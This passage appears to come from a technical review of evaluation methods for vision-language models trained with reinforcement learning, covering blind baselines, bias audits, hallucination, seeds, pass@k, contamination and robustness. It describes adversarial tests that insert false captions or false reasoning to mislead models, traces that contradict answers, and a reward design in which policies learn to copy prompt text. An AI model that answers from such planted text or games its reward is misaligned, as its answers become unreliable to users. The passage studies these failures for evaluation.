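Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the extra accuracy that images provided. In these counts, however, Gemini 3 Pro gained more from images than it scored without them on both MicroVQA (36.7 points versus 32.1%) and MedXpertQA-MM (39.9 points versus 37.9%). On all three benchmarks, it was the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them.

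The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. All the VQA-RAD questions in the test have yes/no answers, so a model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies gives a fairer ratio. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, so GPT-5.1 scored 22.9 points above chance without images and 51 points above chance with them, which lowers its score from 63% to 45%. A high score shows that the benchmark can't be used to tell whether a model used the images. As Asadi and colleagues note, it doesn't show that the model ignores images when it has them.

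The wording of the blind test affects the result. When the team told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they removed the image without telling the model. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns when it assumes an image is present, but not when it is guessing. That explanation is speculative, since the extra instruction could also make the model more cautious. Either way, the evaluator should remove the image and leave the prompt unchanged.

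Vision-language models often describe an image even when none is provided. On 200 questions about images that didn't exist, the tested models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. A failed image upload during an evaluation can therefore go unnoticed, because the answers look normal and the score may fall by less than half.

### Removing the questions that models answer blind

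The obvious fix is to delete every question that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues deleted each question that any of the three models in the table answered correctly this way, which left between 23% and 26% of each benchmark. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 67.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 68%. On MicroVQA, the accuracy of all three models fell from above 60% to between 15% and 23%. Random guessing among five options would give 20%.

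The selection itself causes part of this. If three models guess at random and independently among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of the questions, so the procedure deletes many sound questions by chance. It also leaves only questions where each model's text-based guess is wrong. A model that partly relies on such guesses will do worse on these than on typical questions that need the image. The team reports that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, but both changes were swaps between second and third place that sampling error alone could produce. The swapped models ended 1.1 points apart on about 430 questions in one benchmark and 2.0 points apart on about 510 in the other.

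A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if the developer removes only the questions that the starting model answers correctly without the image. The starting model's blind accuracy on the remaining questions is then zero by construction. The trained model will guess some of them correctly, which looks as if it had learned a new shortcut. The developer should filter with both models, then measure blind accuracy again with fresh samples.

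### Training a blind model on the test set

Blind accuracy measures what a model can already answer from text alone. When evaluating training, it is just as important to measure what a model can learn to answer from text. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the commercial multimodal models in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists did on average. The underlying model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it had probably learned patterns linking the benchmark's questions to their answers rather than memorized the answers.

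Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, turn this weakness into an audit that a benchmark's designers can run before release:

1. Split the benchmark's questions at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a text-only model, here Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts.
3. Test it on the remaining part. A question's bias score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is partial credit for how close the answer comes.
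4. Repeat with a different part left out each time, until every question has a bias score from a model that didn't train on it.
5. Average the bias scores and subtract the average that the same model gets without fine-tuning. The difference measures how much a model can learn from patterns in the test itself.
6. Rewrite the questions with the highest bias scores, vary their answers or remove them, and then run the audit again, because removing questions can create new patterns.

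The procedure takes 36 minutes on one H200 processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of indoor videos. The table gives the text-only model's average scores.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
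| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (university exams) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The benchmarks with large differences generate their questions from templates. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2, and nearly all dishwashers are about 90 centimetres in their longest dimension. In 60 of the 64 CV-Bench depth questions that compare books with another object, the books are closer. Scores in an ordinary blind test are about 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which makes them look equally safe, but fine-tuning added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and only 5.4 on MMStar.

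### How well the repairs worked

For VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote filters by hand for each type of question and removed 54% of the questions. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions from the same templates and tested it on the full and reduced benchmarks. Its score without video was 44.7 on the full benchmark and 32.0 on the reduced one, while its score with video was 57.1 and 48.7. The difference between the scores with and without video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing 54% of the questions at random left the difference at 12.4, so the increase came from which questions the filters removed.

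Automatic removal worked less well than the hand-made version. At the same removal rate, it raised the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7 points when it treated each question type separately. A lighter version that removed about 20% of the questions did not change the difference. The hand-made version removed questions unevenly, however, deleting 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Scores on the two versions of the benchmark therefore measure different mixtures of skills, and Brown and colleagues release the smaller one as a separate test.

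On MMMU, the method failed to identify the questions that models can answer without the image. GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions this way, yet fine-tuning on the test barely improved the text-only model. MMMU's questions have no common template, so models that answer them without the image probably rely on knowledge from pretraining, such as facts about anatomy or art history. Removing the 100 questions with the largest gains from fine-tuning increased the difference between a test model's scores with and without images from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 points found when 100 questions were removed at random.

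The audit's results also depend on the model that runs it. Replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B changed about 40% of the 1,000 questions ranked as most suspicious. It is safer to keep every question and report the gain from training separately for questions with low and high bias scores than to treat one pruned version as the clean benchmark.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer tests a model on 100 image questions before and after reinforcement learning.

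| Condition | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With images | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Without images | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| Difference | 20 | 22 | +2 |

Suppose that after training, a model answers ten more questions correctly with the images and eight more without them. Whatever enables it to answer those eight without the images is still available when it has them. If it used to get those eight wrong even with the images, they account for eight of the ten new correct answers, and the images would be needed for only the other two.

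Brown and colleagues' experiment is a real example of this, although it used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. On the original VSI-Bench, training raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without it. On the version with fewer shortcuts, the score rose by 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without it.

The subtraction gives a visual gain of two points, but the true gain could be as high as ten or as low as zero. The eight questions that the model newly answers blind might be ones it already answered correctly with the images. They would then add nothing to the score with images, and all ten new correct answers could depend on the pictures. The visual gain could also be zero, because the model may need the image for all ten questions but extract the same information as before and now do the arithmetic correctly. Zhang and colleagues' experiments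 with blank training images, described earlier, suggest that this happens.

Refusals can also distort the result. Suppose the untrained model declines to answer 20 questions when it has no image, and the trained model guesses on all of them. With four options per question, the trained model gets about five right by chance, so blind accuracy rises although the model has learned nothing about the questions. The evaluator should count refusals separately.

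Sampling error also makes the final difference uncertain. Even with 500 questions, each of the four accuracies has a standard error of about two points. If they were independent, the standard error of the final difference would be above four points. Using the same questions throughout reduces it, but detecting a 2-point difference would still require far more data.

### Testing perception separately

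Comparing the four results (before and after training, with and without images) question by question removes some of the ambiguity, because it shows whether the model still gets the newly correct questions wrong without the image. To separate perception from reasoning, the evaluator also needs questions that require almost no reasoning, such as what value a bar has or where an object is. Matched images, in which one fact changes and the question stays the same, work well for this. In Ye and colleagues' matched plots, replacing the test images with gray ones reduced the trained model's success at finding the unnamed point to zero.

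*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) separately tested vision, reasoning and the connection between them at successive stages of training. Benchmark averages rose from one stage to the next, but none of these abilities improved steadily.

*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reports results more favourable to reinforcement learning. The study trained agents with GRPO in four simulated environments. Success rose from 1.6% to 81.3% in one and from 13.5% to 80.4% in another. Accuracy on separate visual questions about the environments also improved, and by more than it did with supervised fine-tuning. The paper's interpretation is that the agents learned where to direct their attention but didn't get better at perception. Either change could improve answers to visual questions, so even a direct visual test can't show on its own which one occurred.

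### Hallucination as a separate outcome

A model can become more accurate at visual mathematics while making more false statements about images. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-VL models with eight models built from them and trained to reason before answering. The reasoning models did worse on five tests of perception and hallucination, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone declined less than those that had supervised fine-tuning first.

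RH-Bench measures reasoning and perception together, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions from existing benchmarks. The questions are either multiple-choice or open-ended. For open-ended perception questions, GPT-4o scores each response from 0 to 6, and a score below 3 counts as a hallucination.

The team then varied the length of the reasoning trace. They capped the number of tokens, made the model continue by adding the word "Wait", or shifted its internal vectors in a direction that separates long traces from short ones. At each length they recorded reasoning accuracy R and perception accuracy H, and rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. Their measure, RH-AUC, is the area under the curve of H against R, with the points in order of increasing R:

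```
RH-AUC = sum over neighbouring points of
    (R_next − R) × (H_next + H) / 2
```

In an invented example, a model's rescaled reasoning scores at three lengths are 0, 0.5 and 1, and its perception scores are 1, 0.8 and 0. The area under the curve of perception against reasoning is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. If perception had fallen in a straight line, the area would be 0.5, so 0.65 means the model kept most of its perception until the reasoning score was high. The nine models in the main comparison scored between 0.46 and 0.63.

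The rescaling makes RH-AUC hard to interpret alone. If each model's own lowest and highest scores set the scale, a model whose perception accuracy drops from 80% to 70% can get the same RH-AUC as one that drops from 40% to 30%. RH-AUC also ranks models differently than accuracy does. ThinkLite-VL-7B had the highest perception accuracy, 63.3%, but an RH-AUC of only 0.52, while Ocean-R1-7B had 62.3% accuracy and the highest RH-AUC. A report should give the raw accuracies at each length alongside RH-AUC.

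Accuracy usually rose with the length of the reasoning trace and then fell. It peaked at shorter lengths for perception questions than for mathematics questions, so an evaluation at one fixed length can favour either ability. Removing the trace's content lowered accuracy on both types of question. Shortening traces therefore helps only up to a point, at least for models trained to reason.

### Whether longer reasoning causes the errors

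Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model produces the next one. A reasoning model gave less weight to image tokens and more to the instruction than the original model did, and lengthening the trace reduced the weight on the image further. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in two reasoning models on 300 photographs.

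This is only moderate evidence. Attention weights add up to one, so each extra word in the trace can reduce the image's share, even if the model has already extracted what it needs. Shifting a model's internal vectors may also change more than the length of its reasoning. Liu and colleagues' models all derive from Qwen2.5-VL but differ in their training data, so the comparison between training methods is observational. At 7 billion parameters, it includes only four models trained with reinforcement learning alone and two that had supervised fine-tuning first.

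Newer models show a related pattern. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) examined questions that Qwen3-VL models answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. The reasoning traces for those questions were 1.41 times the average length for the 235-billion-parameter model, 1.12 times for the 32-billion one and 1.22 times for the 8-billion one. The extra length could be a symptom rather than a cause of the errors, since a model may write more when it is unsure.

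Fang and colleagues examined whether errors in the reasoning trace lead to errors in the answer. They had reasoning models describe photographs and used CHAIR to check the trace and the final description for objects that were not in the photograph. When the trace mentioned such an object, most final descriptions did too, a higher rate than in the original model's descriptions. When the trace mentioned none, the final description almost never mentioned any.

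The paper calls this a causal analysis, but it sorts existing responses into groups without changing them. A cluttered photograph could cause errors in both the reasoning trace and the final description, and the description often repeats the trace. A direct test would insert a false object into a correct trace, or delete one from an incorrect trace, and have the model answer again with the same image.

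The team's training results come closer to such a test. Their method first fine-tunes the model on its own traces with the least informative 10% of tokens removed, then trains it to prefer traces that a larger model has corrected. For one model, Orsta-R1, the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the photograph fell from 40.7% to 35.3%. When the team kept the preference loss on traces but dropped the preference loss on the trace and answer together, the share was 39.7%, the same as after the first stage alone. So either the loss on traces didn't improve the traces, or better traces weren't enough to improve the answers. With 300 photographs, each figure has a standard error of nearly three points, which is too large for a firm conclusion.

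A model can produce a correct reasoning trace and then give an answer that contradicts it. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studies this as a separate failure. Evaluations should report hallucination separately, whatever its cause, along with how much of the image each description covers.

### Using several training runs

Two runs with the same settings give different models, because the random seed affects the order of the data and the responses that the policy samples. Ye and colleagues' two long runs ended 1.7 points apart on geometry, so a gain of that size from a single run may be luck. Two of the three Vision-SR1 gains described earlier were no larger than 1.7 points.

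*DyCo-RL* (2026) followed a better practice by training both its own method and plain GRPO with three seeds and keeping the evaluation settings fixed. The average score rose from 47.4 to 49.2 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 55.8 to 58.1 for a 7-billion-parameter model, with modest variation between runs. A lucky seed is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation and the method's developers did the testing themselves.

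Measurements of bias vary too. When Brown and colleagues repeated their audit, the result for VSI-Bench hardly changed, but the gain on CV-Bench ranged from about 13 to 18 points.

### Keeping the prompt and the scoring the same

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on one prompt format. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) found that a trained model can beat its starting model on that format but lose accuracy sharply when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. Comparing the two models only on the training format overstates the gain, so it is better to test both on several wordings, including one that suits the starting model.

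Scores also depend on how answers are extracted and judged. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) uses a fixed system prompt and checks answers with a rule, then uses a model judge when the rule is inconclusive. *Unlocking the Potential of Difficulty Prior in RL-based Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to extract and judge answers. Both methods are reasonable, but the difference between a score from one and a score from the other reflects the change in scoring as well as the effect of training.

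In Brown and colleagues' audit, the text-only model often began its CV-Bench answers with a word instead of an option letter before fine-tuning. The measured gain from fine-tuning was 13.1 points when those answers received the credit of a random guess, and 18.4 points when they were counted as wrong. The model and its answers were the same in both cases, so the scoring rule alone accounts for the 5.3-point difference. Reinforcement learning with a format reward can inflate measured gains in the same way, because it makes answers easier to extract.

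Decoding settings can also affect comparisons between models. *What MLLMs Learn about When They Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compared 13 open models, running each with its developers' recommended settings. This is sensible for someone choosing a model, but the difference between two models' scores then includes the effect of their settings.

### Giving the untrained model as many attempts

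Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy by making a model more consistent on questions that it already solves occasionally. To detect this, evaluators let both models answer each question k times and record pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer. For a question that a model answers correctly with probability p, the chance is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Suppose an untrained model solves each of two questions 10% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never solves the other. Its accuracy with one attempt rises from 10% to 50%. If the models get 32 attempts at each question, the untrained model has about a 97% chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model still solves only one of the two.

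*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that training raised language models' accuracy with one attempt, but the trained models solved no problems that the original models couldn't solve with enough attempts. *Vision-EKIPL* (2025) found something similar for images. Reason-RFT, a vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning, outperformed its original model when both had few attempts but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. *Vision-EKIPL* promotes a method that competes with Reason-RFT, so an independent test would be more convincing.

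However, there is clear evidence that more sampling can't explain some gains from training. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), the starting vision-language model found no valid route in navigation tasks of five or more steps and two or more turns, even with 512 attempts. After training on routes of up to five steps and two turns, the model solved some with six or seven steps and some with three turns.

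*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments on text, reinforcement learning added new abilities only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could do reliably. Pretraining often leaves too little room for improvement on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, but unfamiliar navigation tasks can meet both conditions.

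Pass@k is nearly useless for multiple-choice questions. With four options and 16 attempts, random guessing finds the correct answer at least once 99% of the time, so comparing pass@k before and after training requires open-ended questions. Pass@k also can't show whether a gain comes from better visual understanding, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison without the images.

### Checking for contamination

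A model may have trained on a benchmark's questions. Asadi and colleagues found that adding the benchmark's name to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. They take this as a sign that the model learned the benchmarks' patterns from public training questions and leaked test questions. The result doesn't prove that the model memorized particular answers, since the model can also infer from the name what kind of question to expect. All the prompts in their main experiment included the benchmark's name, so the blind accuracies reported above benefit from this effect.

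Comparing a model with its own starting point doesn't rule out memorization. If the starting model recalls an answer only some of the time, training can make it recall the answer more often, which looks like a gain in ability. The developer should search the reinforcement learning data for the test images as well as the test questions, because the model may have seen a test image with a different question. When the pretraining data can't be searched, as is usually the case, the best check is to test the model on private questions or questions written after the starting model's release. VQA-RAD would be a poor choice because its images and cases come from a free online database.

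### What a report should contain

The table lists the minimum for a claim that training improved visual understanding. Every row applies to the model both before and after training.

| Result to report | Details | Other explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with images | Same prompts, answer extraction and decoding; share of unreadable answers | Better formatting |
| Blind accuracy | Same prompt with the image removed; chance level; refusals | Better guessing from text |
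| Accuracy by bias score | Gains on low-bias and high-bias questions | Patterns in the benchmark |
| Accuracy on simple visual questions | Matched images where possible, with credit only if both answers are right | Better reasoning with the same perception |
| Hallucination rate | Amount of detail in the responses; results at several trace lengths | Accuracy gained at the cost of false statements |
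| Results for each seed | At least three training runs, and as many for the baseline method | A lucky run |
| Accuracy with one attempt and with many | Equal attempts for both models, on questions with open answers | More consistent use of existing abilities |
| Contamination check | Search for test questions and images; results on private or newer questions | Memorized answers |

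## Testing robustness to misleading text and altered images

A model can do well on every row of that table and still fail when a user misdescribes a photograph or the photograph is blurred. A robustness test deliberately adds such errors or blur and compares the model's answers before and after.

### Invariance and sensitivity

*What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness for robot policies as invariance and sensitivity. A policy's actions should stay about the same when irrelevant features of the scene change, such as the texture of the table (invariance), and should change when relevant ones do, such as the position of the object to pick up (sensitivity). The definition also works for questions about images. If someone asks which bar in a chart is tallest, changing the background colour shouldn't affect the answer, but making a different bar the tallest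 should.

A model that ignores the image gets a perfect score on a test that measures only invariance, because its answers never change when the image does. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a real robot that puts named objects into containers, using a policy trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. With a distracting object near its wrist camera, the robot reached for the wrong object in 68% of trials. Removing the wrist camera reduced this to 12%, but it also reduced how often the robot selected the instructed object, from 88% to 48%, and its overall success, from 42% to 26%.

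They therefore combine both requirements in one score. R is how much the robot's actions change after an irrelevant edit, relative to its normal actions. S is the fraction of the required change that the robot makes after a relevant edit. Both are limited to between 0 and 1.

```
combined score = 2 × S × (1 − R) / (S + (1 − R))
```

For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator could measure R as the share of answers that change after an irrelevant edit, and S as the share that switch to the new correct answer after a relevant edit. The following models are invented.

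| Model | Unchanged after irrelevant edits | Correctly changed after relevant edits | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reacts to almost any edit | 40% | 80% | 53% |
| Uses the relevant evidence | 90% | 80% | 85% |

Liu and colleagues compared their score with failures in separate robot trials. Across 36 trained policies, those with higher combined scores tended to fail less often (rank correlation 0.72). The correlation was 0.44 for invariance alone, 0.38 for sensitivity alone and 0.31 for ordinary task success. The policies came from 12 training setups with three seeds each, so they are not independent. The combined score's correlation exceeded that of task success by a margin with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.68.

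### Stopping or misdirecting the reasoning

Text in the prompt can contradict the image, and a robust model should then answer from the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, by Zhao and colleagues at Apple, tests this on five open models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. The main questions come from five test sets on simple skills such as counting objects and judging their positions. The team changed the text in three ways:

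- **Stop thinking:** They fill the reasoning trace with an empty remark and close it, so that the model has to answer at once.
- **Wrong reasoning:** They begin the trace with a false statement, such as that the image shows five chairs, and let the model continue from there.
- **Wrong caption:** They put the false statement before the question, as a description of the image.

The false statement always supports a wrong answer, which a program usually picks at random from the other options.

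Stopping the reasoning made little difference on average. Across the 25 combinations of model and test set, accuracy rose in 12, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one.

| Model | Average change in accuracy, in points | Range over the five test sets |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | +0.65 | −1.40 to +6.15 |
| Video-R1 | −0.32 | −0.97 to +0.32 |
| Vision-R1 | −0.65 | −2.25 to +0.19 |
| VLAA-Thinker | +0.18 | −1.18 to +1.30 |
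| ViGoRL-Spatial | +2.25 | +0.97 to +5.18 |

The two largest gains from stopping the reasoning, for SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, were on a set of about 310 multi-step questions, where one would expect the reasoning trace to help most. The starting model scored 61.2% on that set, higher than all five trained models when they reasoned normally. Results varied more on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a harder benchmark of everyday scenes, where stopping the reasoning lowered VLAA-Thinker's score by 6.4 points and raised Vision-R1's by 4.2. For basic spatial questions, at least, these models could usually skip the trace without losing much accuracy.

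The false statements did far more harm. Wrong reasoning and wrong captions both lowered accuracy substantially, although some models held up well on some test sets. The models differed more when given wrong reasoning than when given wrong captions. With wrong reasoning, the accuracy of several models nearly collapsed on MME-RealWorld-Lite and V*-Bench, which tests fine visual detail.

Adding a short disclaimer, "But I might be wrong" after a wrong caption or "But I think" after wrong reasoning, recovered part of the lost accuracy. To check whether any extra text disturbs the models, the team also tried the caption "This is an image", which left accuracy almost unchanged. Correct captions and correct reasoning raised accuracy considerably, but less so with a disclaimer. So the models respond to both the content of the text and how confident its wording is. It is reasonable for a model that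 can't make out the image to rely less on a hesitant caption, but a model that checked the caption against a clear image would give the same answer with or without the disclaimer.

The models rarely chose "I'm not sure" when it was an option, so being forced to guess doesn't fully explain their answers. SpaceR chose it for 6.7% of questions with a wrong caption and 6.3% of questions without one. Vision-R1 chose it less than 1% of the time in both cases.

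### How far a caption can move a box

The team also asked models to draw a box around a described object in RefCOCOg, a set of 9,602 descriptions of objects in 2,600 photographs. If the object was on the left, the added caption said that the image "features an object on the right side". The caption doesn't mention the described object and may be true, so a model should ignore it. The table gives the share of boxes that matched well without added text, then the relative loss in average overlap with the correct box when the caption was added.

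| Model | Good boxes, normal prompt | Loss with wrong caption | Loss with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (starting model) | 86.4% | 6% | – |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1% | 6% | 22% |
| SpaceR | 75.6% | 39% | 80% |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4% | 13% | 11% |
| Video-R1 | 49.7% | 52% | 19% |

Given a wrong caption, three of the four trained models lost more performance than their base model. Reinforcement learning may not be the cause, because the four also differ in their training data and most had supervised fine-tuning first. Video-R1's box moved in the direction the caption suggested for 70% of the descriptions. Random movement would produce at most about 50%, so the caption was steering the model and not just confusing it.

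SpaceR's results show that robustness on one task is a poor predictor of robustness on another. It was among the models that best resisted wrong reasoning on multiple-choice questions, but it lost most of its ability to locate objects when given the same kind of text.

### Closed models

Zhao and colleagues ran the multiple-choice tests on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models failed in the same ways but less often, and a disclaimer often restored accuracy to near normal. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate and the most robust.

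The models' mistakes show that a wrong caption tests how a model handles conflicts between text and image, as well as what it perceives. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to make the image fit the caption. When another caption claimed that there were no bananas in the picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four, noted the contradiction, decided that the statement was a premise of the puzzle and answered zero. An evaluator can distinguish this kind of error from a failure of perception by repeating the test with an explicit instruction to answer from the image alone.

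The paper takes the gap between open and closed models as a sign that open reinforcement learning methods fall short. The wrong-caption results are evidence of a gap, since every model received the same kind of text, but they don't show that the training methods caused it, because the closed models also differ in size, data and much else. The wrong-reasoning results are harder to compare because the team could write the beginning of an open model's reasoning trace directly, but could only instruct a closed model to start from the false statement. They also left out cases in which a closed model refused or returned nothing.

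### Low uncertainty is a poor warning sign

It would help if a misled model at least became less certain. To measure uncertainty, Zhao and colleagues calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities for the answer letters:

```
entropy = −(sum over the options of p × log p)
```

With four equally likely options, the entropy is 1.39. If one option has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17, whether or not the favoured option is correct.

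Wrong reasoning pushed the probability of the correct answer letter close to zero in VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, while entropy changed only moderately, so these models were confidently wrong. Adding "But I think" moved much of the probability back to the correct letter, so they still had the information needed to answer.

Stopping the reasoning had the opposite effect, raising entropy over the answer tokens in all 20 reported combinations of model and test set, including those where accuracy improved. The paper describes the models' predictions as more cautious and better calibrated without the reasoning trace. Higher entropy means less confidence, but calibration requires the probabilities to match how often the answers are right.

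The team then asked whether a model's certainty on the normal question predicts which answers will survive a misleading prompt. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. For wrong captions, low entropy scored between 0.49 and 0.71, depending on the model. The probability the model gave the correct letter did better, at 0.64 to 0.73, but calculating it requires knowing the right answer, so a developer can use it to study a model on a benchmark but not to flag unreliable answers in deployment.

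### Judging whether the trace and the answer agree

Some models gave the right answer after a wrong start to the trace, so the team checked whether they had corrected the mistake. Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, read each question, trace and answer, and judged whether the trace's final conclusion matched the answer, regardless of whether the answer was correct. A trace could reverse an earlier conclusion and still count as a match.

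Judging whether a response is consistent is fairly easy, and the judge was well checked. Three people labelled each of 600 responses from two models, and all three agreed on 92.3% of them. The judge agreed with the majority on 91.8%. It called 41 consistent responses inconsistent and only 8 inconsistent ones consistent, so reported consistency is probably a few points too low.

A wrong start to the trace can lead to four outcomes.

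| Conclusion of the trace | Final answer | Consistent? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Yes | The model corrected the false statement |
| Wrong | Correct | No | The answer did not follow from the trace |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | The model accepted the false statement |
| Correct | Wrong | No | The model corrected the trace but not the answer |

Many correct answers came with traces that contradicted them (second row). The models that best resisted misleading text were also the least consistent, even on unaltered questions. A high consistency score can come from wrong answers with matching traces (third row) as easily as from correct ones (first row), so an evaluator should report all four counts. Inconsistent responses were less common with wrong captions, but correct answers with contradictory traces still made up roughly 10–15% of the total. When a caption misled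 a model, the trace and the answer usually both repeated the caption's error.

Even a perfect consistency score wouldn't show that the trace caused the answer, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A model could choose "yellow" because of the word "banana" and then write a description of yellow skin to match. The wrong-reasoning test alters the trace directly and shows that a trace can influence the answer in VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. But the models didn't write the inserted text themselves, and accuracy barely changed when the team removed the reasoning. The trace may therefore have much less influence on ordinary questions than the test suggests.

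### What happens to consistency during training

To see how these weaknesses develop, the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions. Answers in the right format received a reward of 1 if correct and 0.1 if wrong. They used no penalty for drifting from the starting model. A second run added 2,100 geometry problems, and a third also added misleading and helpful text.

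In the third run, each spatial or counting question had a 60% chance of being left unaltered and a 10% chance each of coming with a wrong caption, a correct caption, a wrong start to the trace or a correct start to the trace. The correct versions matter because a policy trained only on wrong captions could learn to reject every caption without using the image.

During training, accuracy rose on both normal and misleading prompts. The added text made the policy much more robust to wrong captions, bringing its accuracy close to that on normal questions. It helped less against wrong reasoning, perhaps because models strongly tend to continue a line of thought that they appear to have started.

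Meanwhile, consistency generally fell, even on unaltered questions and even with the added text. The reward doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on whether the trace supports the answer. The team warns that results varied a lot between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets. The benefit of the geometry problems is therefore uncertain, since it is smaller than the improvement on wrong captions.

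They next rewarded a correct answer only if a Qwen3 model judged the reasoning trace consistent with it. This kept accuracy and consistency from diverging. Part of the improvement may be specific to the judge, because a Qwen3 model also measured the result. The reward requires much more compute than simply checking the answer, and it did not make the policy robust to misleading text.

Combining the consistency reward with the added text seems the natural next step, but early attempts were unstable and often ended in collapse. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Half the added captions are correct, so a policy that copies every caption into its trace and its answer is right half the time and always consistent. Suppose a policy that uses the image is right 75% of the time, and its trace supports 60% of those correct answers. Ignoring the format reward, the average rewards on captioned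 questions are:

| Policy | Reward for correct answers | Reward for correct and consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the caption | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uses the image | 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 |

The 75% and 60% figures are invented, but the result fits the team's explanation that the combined reward favours following whatever text the prompt supplies. In one example, a wrong caption said that an image showed celery sticks. The policy trained with added text alone wrote its own description of the scene and answered "carrot sticks", while the policy trained with both changes repeated "celery sticks" in the trace and the answer. A larger share of wrong captions would reduce the reward for copying, but too many would train the policy to disregard captions in general.

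### Altered images

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that distracting text often harms vision-language models more than changes to the image do. Image tests are still necessary because blur, noise and unfamiliar camera angles are common in practice. They are also harder to design, because whether a change is irrelevant depends on the question. Rotating a photograph doesn't alter the number of dogs in it but can alter which dog is on top. Similarly, a colour shift doesn't affect counting questions but can invalidate questions about colour. Strong blur can make a question unanswerable by erasing the label it asks about. Evaluators should therefore have people try the altered questions first, and should test several strengths of each change.

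Training with altered images is an obvious remedy. *NoisyRollout* (2025) adds distorted images to reinforcement learning for visual reasoning. Zhao and colleagues list it among methods that aim at robustness but have uncertain benefits for basic perception and handling misleading text. DVRP, described earlier, goes further by penalizing the policy when noise changes its output and rewarding it when masking changes its output. BiPS (2025) also trains question-answering models with one objective for consistency and another for separation.

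Peng and colleagues adapted the idea behind BiPS to robots and measured success under several new visual conditions. Their policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. For each camera image, the training program makes two altered copies. One removes distracting objects and changes the background, and the other moves the target object. The loss, which training minimizes, is

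```
PPO loss + α × KL(original, irrelevant change)
    − β × min(c, KL(original, relevant change))
```

The KL terms work as in DVRP, and the cap c limits how much the policy can gain by exaggerating its reactions. PAPO collapsed through such exaggeration when its weight was too large. The table gives success rates for one policy, π0.5, on a simulated task of placing an object on a plate.

| New condition | Ordinary PPO | With both added terms |
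|---|---|---|
| Table texture | 63.5% | 80.2% |
| Lighting | 28.5% | 51.7% |
| Position and angle of the target | 56.5% | 69.4% |
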